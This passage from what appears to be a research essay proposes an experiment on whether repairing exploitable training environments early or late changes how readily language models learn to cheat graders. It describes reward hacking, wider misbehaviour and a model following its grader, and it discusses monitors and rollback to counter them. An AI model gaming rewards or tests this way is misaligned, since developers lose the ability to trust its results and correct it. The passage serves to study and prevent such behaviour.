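The evidence suggests that prevention is better than repair, but none of these experiments tested the same repair at two different times. Jose and Stastny compared an open loophole with one closed from the start. Khalifa and colleagues compared filtering before training with penalties afterwards, which are different remedies.

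A direct test would take one model and train three groups of copies, with several runs in each because results vary so much:

- One group trains only in the repaired environment.
- Another trains with the loophole open until it cheats routinely, and then continues in the repaired environment.
- A third also learns to cheat, but the researchers then go back to a version saved just before anyone noticed and continue from there in the repaired environment.

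After the repair, all three would get the same amount of training on tasks that an honest model can solve. The researchers would then move them to new environments with different loopholes and measure how soon cheating became common. They would also test for wider misbehaviour, with and without reminders of the original environment.

The speed at which a model learns to cheat in a new environment matters because a habit too weak to notice could still make it learn sooner. Suppose the odds of cheating double every ten training steps. A model that begins by cheating in 0.1 percent of attempts would take about 100 steps to reach 50 percent. A model that begins at 2 percent would take about 56 steps, but a small sample of its first attempts would probably show no cheating.

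If the groups turned out alike, developers could patch loopholes as they appeared, much as leagues do. But if the models repaired late cheated sooner, when a loophole was fixed would matter as much as how well it was fixed. Automated searches for loopholes would then be most useful before training, and a monitor would need to cancel the reward for a hack before the model learned from it. Going back to a saved version of the model would be safer than patching, as long as that version had not begun to learn the hack.

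Such a result would also strengthen the case for changing the players, because developers will miss some loopholes however early they look. Inoculation is currently the best-supported precaution against the wider misbehaviour, though it does not stop the hacking itself. If even the models trained only in the repaired environment increasingly followed their grader, as o3 did, repairing environments would not be enough at any stage.
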